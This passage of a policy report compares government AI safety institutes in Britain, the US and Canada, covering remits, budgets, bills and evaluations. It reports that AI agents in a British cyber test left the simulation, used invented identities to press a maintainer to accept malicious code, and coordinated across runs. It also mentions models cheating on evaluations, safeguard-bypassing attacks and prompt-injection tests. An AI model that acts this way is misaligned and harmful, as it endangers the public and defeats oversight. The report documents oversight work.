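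Khlaaf's criticism is harder to test this way. The institute has published unfavourable results. In February 2026 it described an automated attack that got past the safeguards of the best-defended systems, and in July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. But no title in the list concerns the use of frontier models by armed forces, which was her subject, though any such work with the defence laboratory could well be secret. The institute has also moved further from the insulation she wanted, signing a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and collaborating with Microsoft and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs in 2026. It says openly that its access depends on such relationships, and a critic can fairly object to that dependence.

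### The incident of summer 2026

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The cause was a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. Some of the agents had gone outside the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, and in August it published an account, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

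In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into publicly used software. It invented identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute counted 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The one-in-five rate is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

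The test conditions explain part of the behaviour. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as in the Zero Energy tests, and given the agents open internet access. It had not told them to leave real people alone. Some tasks contained mistakes that made them look impossible to solve by the intended route, but agents also behaved this way in some runs where their instructions were correct, so faulty tasks are not a full explanation. The institute admitted that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved.

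Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents at AI companies were a stunt to show off powerful new products. That is hard to believe in the institute's case, because a government body gains little from announcing that its experiment had targeted members of the public and that its monitoring had been inadequate.

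The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. Evaluators now have to justify internet access for a test, which they had previously granted by default in cyber work. New monitoring can flag or block actions outside a test's scope while it runs. The institute also redesigned its evaluations to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and set limits in advance on how far it could get.

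On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation activity. It called this the first phase of the work. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is also part of the government, had helped. For an outside review, the institute had turned to METR, an independent American evaluator, but in August the two were still settling what the review would cover.

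The institute also researched the incident. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than the company's earlier models had. In October it published another post, on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

### A role in technical best practice

In the incident report, the institute had drawn the wider lesson that capable agents could cause harm while working inside a laboratory, before the public had access to them and without anyone intending misuse. Tests shortly before release come too late to prevent such harm. On 12 October 2026, AISI proposed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help developers with the earlier stages.

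The proposal followed a speech by Burnham at the United Nations on 22 September, in which he committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and transparently. In its post, the institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear during development. It then sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent. The trade journalist Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described the post as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models.

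The institute plans to work out good practice with developers and other technical bodies, including the US centre, and let the results inform formal technical standards later. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", so a company that ignores the advice breaks no rule. That could change if a standards body adopted some of the practices and a law or government contract then required them, but the institute controls neither step.

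This is still a larger role than the institute had in 2023, when it examined models that companies had built in their own way. It now also proposes how companies should build them, and part of the Treasury's £120 million is for developing standards. At the end of November Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked AI companies to work with it on new standards. He also suggested to the MPs that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", might check how developers manage risk. That would go well beyond voluntary advice, and he did not say who would employ the experts or what would happen if a company turned them away.

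Cavanaugh and Camilleri see an opportunity here for the institute because it has the technical staff for such work and belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. They also warn against overstretching that staff and advise the institute not to become a research funder, although it already funds some research through the Alignment Project.

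## How the United States built its centre and changed its remit

The United States also founded its institute by executive decision, but put it in a standards agency, NIST. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Congress did not pass a law to set it up.

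NIST is not a regulator, so a developer could show it a model without risking a fine. Its scientists also had long experience checking whether two laboratories measure the same thing in the same way.

One drawback of housing the US centre at NIST was that NIST does most of its work in the open, whereas Britain's case for a public evaluator rested largely on access to secrets. The centre's current remit gives it the lead only in unclassified evaluations. In June 2026, when the White House wanted a classified process for testing models, it turned to other agencies.

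### Leaders, money and partners

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that it would concentrate on reducing the risks of models and on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports those aims and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations of their major models. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, gave Kelly a senior team that included a head of international engagement and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

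In February 2024 the department started the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members, including companies and universities. Members help develop guidelines and measurement methods. In 2026 it became the NIST AI Consortium. Because the new name refers to the agency, it should last even if the centre is renamed again.

In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, the institute faced staff cuts. Its defenders appealed partly to competition, the new administration's priority. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that abolishing the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive. The institute survived while the administration dismantled much of Biden's AI policy.

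The centre has since had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration picked a former Anthropic researcher and reversed the decision within days. Mitchell's headline describes this as a change of plan, while *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a hiring followed by a firing. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the same month and resigned in July. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a department official said that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start.

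Arvind Raman then became acting head while also serving as director of NIST. He had recently come to NIST from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering. NIST (2026) announced his confirmation on 6 July, two weeks before Fall's departure became public. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director for the centre within weeks, but in November it still had none.

The Associated Press estimates that the centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. NIST's page on the centre gives no headcount, but the Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" and mentions staff departures. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. That request may be partly self-interested, since a company may prefer one competent federal tester to several that duplicate each other's work.

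### The remit at three dates

Nextgov described the original institute's job as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and giving guidance on reducing them. The institute also worked with allied governments, partly so that companies could compete abroad on equal terms. Safety was a broad idea at this stage, and included watermarking, which has more to do with deception and trust than with weapons.

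In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, replaced this with a list of six functions and told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list on NIST's page in late November 2026 was almost the same. The table compares the two versions and gives an example of each kind of work where one is public.

| Function now | Difference from June 2025 | Example |
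|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry with voluntary standards | "SI" for "AI"; "NIST staff" for the Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST bodies | Draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations (early 2026) |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | "SI" for "AI" | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) |
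| Compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign systems and the state of competition | "SI" for "AI" | Assessment of GLM-5.2 (July 2026) |
| Look for security flaws, back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | "SI" for "AI" | Evaluation of DeepSeek models (September 2025) |
| Work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and the White House science office, on methods and tests | None | – |
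| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and seek American dominance of international standards | "SI" for "AI"; "NIST staff" for the Information Technology Laboratory | – |

The Information Technology Laboratory is the part of NIST that deals with computing and cybersecurity. Replacing its name with "NIST staff" lets the centre work with anyone in the agency but doesn't add or remove a function. The important change of remit therefore came in 2025, and the 2026 renaming hardly altered it.

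People disagreed about that earlier change from the start. Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard's Kennedy School, saw "a deeper change in national priorities" in the new name. On this reading, the government's top priorities had shifted from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies on emerging technologies, took the opposite view. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson pointed out that the new list kept model evaluations and covered risks in both American and foreign models. The organisation also wanted Congress to give the centre more resources and authority, so it had a reason to stress whatever both parties could support.

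Carson was right about the methods, since the centre still tested models under voluntary agreements and wrote guidance within the same agency. But Carvao's reading of the centre's purpose has proved more accurate. Three of the six functions concern foreign rivals or foreign rules, and Nextgov described the task of resisting foreign regulation as new. The centre's published work has followed the new priorities, and its best-known reports since the change are about Chinese models: DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026, then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July.

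His phrase "above all" is too strong, though. The centre signed its May 2026 testing agreements because officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach without guardrails. The British institute's remit is still wider, since it explicitly includes the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The American list does not mention that risk, although the words "such as" before its three examples allow for others.

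### Executive Order 14409 and the new testers

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and gave the job to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and CISA helps defend civilian networks and infrastructure.

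The same three officials decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and so fall under the order's arrangements for early government access. The NSA's director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, described these roles in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). None of the roles he listed went to the centre, which had been leading tests of cyber risk for a year.

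The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the whole arrangement as voluntary. Developers may have their models assessed and may give the government early access, and the order does not authorise compulsory licences. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used its separate export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted in October.

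There is a good argument for giving the NSA this work. A useful test of offensive cyber capability may draw on secret knowledge of vulnerabilities and of how foreign hackers operate, and the NSA has both the knowledge and the people. Budd accepted this argument and asked the White House to let the NSA and the centre work together, because the centre had already earned the trust of the leading developers.

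The case for CISA is weaker. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA has also lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. Moving a task from a small centre with working relationships to CISA would not obviously make the government better able to do it.

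Some officials also doubted that the order needed to assign testing to a new group, because they believed the centre was already doing that work, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal described the order as a victory for Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The centre formally kept all six of its functions, but other agencies gained the power to decide which models mattered most and who could see the results.

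### Did the centre stop publishing?

The Journal also reported on 9 June that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the order. The centre could still test models and share findings inside the government. In a letter dated 26 June, Budd asked for the centre's research to be published "to the extent possible". He reminded the White House that the reports on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

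The centre released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. On 23 July it published a joint study with the British institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

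Both reports are about Chinese models, so the centre may have had permission to publish on foreign systems but not on American ones. The Kimi K3 comparison fits this explanation because it does not name the American models. But the GLM-5.2 assessment names American models and gives their scores, and no published rule confirms or rules out the explanation.

In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". In late November the only news item on the centre's page was still the GLM-5.2 assessment from July. The centre appears to have stopped publishing assessments of particular models, apart from two in July, but it still issues guidance, such as the draft on uplift now open for comment.

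### What an assessment contains

On 16 June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. Its report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long.

The testers downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers they controlled. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set it up correctly. For the mathematics tests, they used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Without it, the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. This makes it hard to accuse the centre of handicapping a Chinese product.

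They then ran tests of hacking, programming, science and mathematics. The table gives percentage scores on six of these tests, with the centre's margins of error. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
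| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.3 ± 1.0 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |

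The measured gap between the four models depends heavily on the test. All four score close to the maximum in school mathematics, so those scores are a poor measure of how far apart they are. On ExploitBench, the models try to build working attacks from 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and they earn points for each stage they reach. Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on this test.

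PortBench is the most useful check on Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2. The centre wrote the test and keeps it private, so developers cannot have trained their models on the answers. Z.ai had put the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older.

To combine the results, the centre used item response theory, a method designed for human examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

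pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on an easier one. The centre estimated difficulty and ability from 15 benchmarks and 35 models, then put ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one and solves it about 91% of the time.

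On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, putting it roughly six months behind. A separate calculation for cyber tasks put it level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The centre calculated these lags by assuming that one number can represent a model's ability and that tasks differ only in difficulty. This assumption is less accurate for a model that is strong in science and weak in programming. The centre chose the formula because it was simple and predicted results well.

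The security findings were mixed. In one test the centre hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they could take over a model working as an office assistant. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests the testers gave it, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, in which they requested an attack without stating a criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

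That last comparison is not quite like for like, because the centre tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers put around the public versions, but tested GLM-5.2 without any. This is realistic for a model that customers can download and run privately. The results might have been different on Z.ai's own service, but someone who has downloaded a model can remove even its built-in refusals.

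For the capability tests, the centre used versions of the three American models with those filters switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. It could download GLM-5.2, the Chinese model the report assessed, without permission, but the comparison depended on Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily providing access to their models.

### "Super Intelligence" and the White House

The centre's present name uses the President's vocabulary and came through Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Other agencies also had to revise their material. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), an explainer that NASA has since updated, now opens with a notice about the order.

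On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to carry out an Accord on Super Intelligence between the White House and six frontier developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Clayton may also let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. The centre already helps industry with voluntary standards, so this could be the second part of its work in five months to face competition from another body.

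In September, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. The centre would be an obvious choice for this work because it already has testing agreements with developers and methods for comparing models, but it would need more staff and a clear instruction to do it.

By November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices as well, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics worry that political staff could alter or hold back findings on matters such as bioweapons to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but an informal arrangement is hard to judge from outside because no public document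 sets out who may change a report.

### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to put the centre, or something like it, into law. The most detailed text is the substitute version of H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee published it in June 2026, two weeks after the report that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing. The bill would create a statutory centre in NIST with $20 million a year, twice the current funding. The centre could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's.

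Some of the bill's provisions bear directly on the events of 2026. The new centre could run classified as well as unclassified evaluations, which would let it do work that Executive Order 14409 gave to other agencies. Its director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. The director could publish any evaluation but would not have to. A director who feared for the job might still keep quiet, because the bill provides neither a fixed term nor protection from dismissal.

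The bill denies the centre any power to regulate. It also protects information that companies hand over. The centre could not publish it without their consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. That would encourage developers to cooperate, but it could also prevent the arrangement that Wählisch recommends for Germany, in which an institute reports serious dangers to an authority that can act on them. The clause covers what a company supplies, but the bill does not make clear whether that includes the centre's own test results.

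Even this legal basis would expire five years after the section became law, although the section authorises money up to the 2032 financial year. An earlier bill, Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act, would also write a centre within NIST into law.

Three other proposals would create a separate regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Such a regulator would need technical staff, and Congress would have to decide whether to build on the centre or set up a competing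 team in the same department.

None of these bills is law, so the centre still depends on decisions that a commerce secretary or a president can reverse without a vote. Lutnick rewrote its remit in a press statement, and officials could pause its reports with an instruction that the public learned about from a newspaper. The British institute has no statute either, yet it has grown under governments of both main parties. An executive decision can create such a body and even keep it running through a change of government, as happened in Washington, but it does much less to protect the body's independence.

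Founders who cannot wait for a legislature can reduce this weakness by publishing rules at the start on who may stop a report, how long the director serves, and which findings go to other agencies. A later government could still change the rules, but it would have to do so openly. A law could go further by requiring the centre to publish an assessment within a set time or tell Congress why it had not, but H.R. 9363 requires neither.

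## How Canada divided the work

Canada set up a small office inside a ministry and paid existing organisations to do most of the research. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024. It had an initial budget of C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That is C$10 million a year, which in US dollars is somewhat less than the US centre gets.

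The office is part of the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It oversees the research agenda and deals with institutes abroad. According to a senior official cited in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024), on launch day the government had still not decided which risks the institute would check for or whether it would ask to test models before release.

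The government presented the institute as a companion to its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was then stuck in a parliamentary committee. Two months later Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, ending the session, and the bill died. The institute therefore started work without that law, and it has no regulatory powers of its own. Its role is to fund research and inform policy, as Lowey (2025) explained in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

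### Two streams of research

CIFAR receives C$27 million, more than half of the original budget, under a contribution agreement, a contract by which the federal government funds an outside organisation's work. CIFAR already ran Canada's national AI strategy, which had built up three research institutes since 2017: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

In this stream, university researchers propose and carry out their own projects. Catherine Régis of Mila and Nicolas Papernot of the Vector Institute direct the programme, with a research council of nine other members from the three institutes, CIFAR, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) invited applications for three of the council's seats. The directors took their first priorities from the international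 safety report led by Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director, and then called for proposals.

The government can also influence the institute's priorities. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists Bengio as chair of a panel, launched in February 2025, that works with the institute to set those priorities.

The second stream goes through the National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, under a memorandum of understanding. The government chooses the subjects, such as cybersecurity or joint work with other countries' institutes, and the council runs the projects, sometimes with partners in Canada or abroad. If CIFAR's money covers the same five years, the remaining C$23 million provides at most C$4.6 million a year for these projects and the office itself.

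It is unclear who owns the results. The CIFAR programme's work will generally be public and open source, according to Lowey, but that doesn't settle who owns it. For the council's projects, neither the launch announcement nor Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament, sets out any terms for the results. A government copying this arrangement would do well to agree on terms at the start, especially for test results that a developer might want to keep private.

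### What the money has bought

CIFAR's first call for proposals closed on 27 February 2025, and on 4 June it announced ten winners. Each received a "Catalyst" grant of C$100,000 for one year, which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes projects on a wide mix of subjects. Gauthier Gidel at Mila planned to automate the search for weaknesses in language models. Sheila McIlraith at the Vector Institute wanted to extract formal rules for AI agents from documents such as training manuals. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, also at Vector, proposed a safety system for chemistry laboratories that run themselves, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box.

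In November 2025 CIFAR added two "Solution Networks", larger collaborations lasting two or three years. One deals with AI-generated material entering the justice system, and the other with AI models that treat speakers of some dialects worse than others. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) gives the year's total as C$2.4 million across 12 projects. Subtracting the ten Catalyst grants leaves C$700,000 for each network, the most that CIFAR had said it would pay for one.

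The 2025 awards came to less than a tenth of CIFAR's C$27 million. The same agreement also helps Mila, Vector and Amii hire staff scientists to work on safety, so the programme costs more than the awards alone. In early 2026 CIFAR announced two more awards, C$1 million in February for a global AI safety initiative and over C$1 million in March for research on the social and technical problems of AI safety. The February award may be the C$1 million the institute promised in July 2025 for alignment research with its British counterpart.

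Much less is public about the government-directed stream. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The government's briefing lists these subjects but not the projects' costs or findings.

The institute has also published a research agenda on AI-generated content, written for the network in July 2025, and a 2026 blog post on what evaluators should disclose. The Vector Institute assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models, and CIFAR counts that study among the programme's achievements. In Canada, a research institute outside government can therefore run an evaluation that a government team might have run in Britain or the United States.

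### One project, from question to prototype

CIPHER, one of the ten Catalyst projects, aims to help civil society groups recognise foreign interference in domestic politics. Matthew Taylor of Amii and the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina proposed a detection tool that combines the judgement of human experts with AI that handles multiple kinds of material, such as text and images. They planned to train the system and then give it to a worldwide network of civil society organisations.

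In January 2026, seven months after the award, Davidson said CIPHER was still under development. By then it was meant to help those organisations detect and neutralise coordinated disinformation campaigns. Davidson gives no detection rate. The false alarm rate matters just as much, because a tool that often mistook ordinary political argument for a foreign campaign could do real damage when used by groups that monitor elections.

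A grant of C$100,000 pays for little more than a postdoctoral researcher or two for a year, so a prototype and some trained people are a realistic result after seven months. The directors also said from the start that they wanted to build a community of safety researchers. The programme has made some progress towards that, with more than 55 experts involved by the end of 2025.

### Which risks came first

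Régis and Papernot decided to begin with current and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy, and discrimination. They postponed work on the possibility that an AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. They also excluded the environmental effects of AI, to keep the money for safety.

There is a reasonable case for putting the nearer harms first, since people are already suffering them and researchers can measure them. They also suit a programme that brings social scientists and lawyers together with computer scientists. Industry had its own reasons to like the choice. Before the launch, Melika Carroll of Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, urged the institute to concentrate on "real-world risk and applications". She argued that start-ups would be more willing to submit products for testing if the tests covered things their customers cared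 about, such as privacy, security and bias.

The objection is that harms from much more capable systems could be far worse, and research on preventing them takes years. Elissa Strome, who heads the national AI strategy at CIFAR, said at the launch that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks, even though immediate problems were urgent. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

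The government has also cited the institute in answer to questions that went beyond its early research priorities. When an MP asked about the race to superintelligence, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, replied that the government had invested C$50 million in the safety institute, according to openparliament.ca, which republishes parliamentary proceedings. In another hearing on the site, Mark Schaan, a senior official in the department, also named the institute when he answered a question about "super AI". However, the research programme that received more than half of the C$50 million had deferred work on superintelligence.

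The directors' boundary was never strict in practice. One of the first ten grants went to Bengio, for work on a guardrail that could monitor AI agents. Another went to Gillian Hadfield of the Vector Institute, who is studying whether debate between AI agents can bring them closer to human values. By January 2026, CIFAR's description of the programme included the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems. These projects are a small part of the whole, but they address problems that would matter more as AI became more capable.

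### Expertise outside the state

By working through Mila, Vector and Amii, Canada gained access to people it could hardly have hired with C$10 million a year. The government has put about C$742 million into its national AI strategy since 2017, and the safety institute could use what that investment had built. Every one of the ten Catalyst projects includes a researcher from at least one of the three institutes. Canada could begin by paying experts to change what they worked on, whereas Britain had to recruit a technical team almost from nothing.

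The programme's advisers and grant recipients come from the same small group. Its directors and some of its research council come from the three institutes, whose researchers won all the first grants. Bengio led the report that set the initial priorities, chairs the panel that advises on later ones, and holds a grant himself. The panel's published role is to advise on priorities, not to choose who gets grants, and a country with few specialists can't easily avoid such overlaps. Still, CIFAR could address suspicions of favouritism by publishing how members step aside when their own institute applies.

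A more serious drawback is that the skills stay mostly outside the state. Grants are good for questions that can wait a year, but they are of little use to a minister who needs an answer about a particular company next month. The government found this after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

OpenAI had banned the killer from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. The killer got round the ban with a second account. In March Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, and the government said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise his office. On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

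Reading a company's protocols, presumably its internal rules for handling dangerous users, is different from testing its model. Reviewers must be able to handle confidential material, understand the system and finish quickly. The institute's report does not appear to have been made public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the small office was capable of the work. Solomon promised "accountability", but someone other than the institute would have to impose any sanction.

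A shortage of computing power also limits independent testing. Papernot said in 2025 that the federal government's C$2 billion for AI computing was "really just keeping us afloat". He suggested research to make outside checks cheaper, including cryptographic methods that would shift the cost of proving that a system has some property from the regulator to the system's developer. That would help an institute without a large laboratory, although someone independent would still have to decide which properties mattered.

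The government is also planning a C$95 million secure computing facility, which the National Research Council and the federal IT agency will lead. It could be useful for sensitive tests if the institute gets time on it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) describes the facility but does not link it to the institute.

### More money, and no named director

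The national strategy of 4 June 2026, "AI for All", promised the institute another C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. This doubles the money committed to the institute. Neither the strategy's entry for the new funding nor the briefing four days later gives a period for spending it. The strategy promises "transparent evaluations", which would mean publishing the methods and results, while the briefing refers to "transparency evaluations", which could mean checking how open developers are. The briefing's wording is probably a slip, but the difference matters to anyone who expects the institute to publish more.

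*National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the same strategy set aside C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses. Safety has a place in Canadian AI policy partly because ministers think it will persuade more people and companies to use AI. The strategy also promises new privacy and online safety laws and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. The entry for the scheme gives the institute no role, though its testing experience would be relevant.

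The Canadian AI Safety Institute does not name a director on its home page. Solomon answers for it in Parliament. Régis and Papernot direct only the research programme at CIFAR, and Strome's job is the national strategy, so none of these three heads the institute. Not naming a director is a weakness because the institute wants companies to trust it with unreleased models, and they need to know who will be responsible for their secrets.

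In July the institute signed a memorandum with its South Korean counterpart (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). In September Solomon said he had talked to other governments about setting up an organisation to tackle AI safety (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In November Canada, other countries and several developers signed a declaration on AI safety and security (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

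On 13 October, Canada and Britain renewed the agreement most likely to affect the institute's own work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) commits them to regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

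Placing Canadian staff with the British testers would be a cheap way to gain experience that grants to universities do not provide. But the governments have so far promised only to explore the idea, and British access to American models can be interrupted, as it was in September. The Canadian government could use the additional C$50 million to pay for a permanent testing team in Ottawa.

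## The other members of the network, and India and China outside it

Most of the network's seven remaining members have less money than the British institute and fewer people who can test a model. The European Union put its testers inside a regulator, and France linked existing agencies. Japan, South Korea and Singapore each placed an institute inside an existing public body or university. Australia has opened a small institute in a ministry, and Kenya takes part without an institute.

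| Member | Founding act | Main job | A product |
|---|---|---|---|
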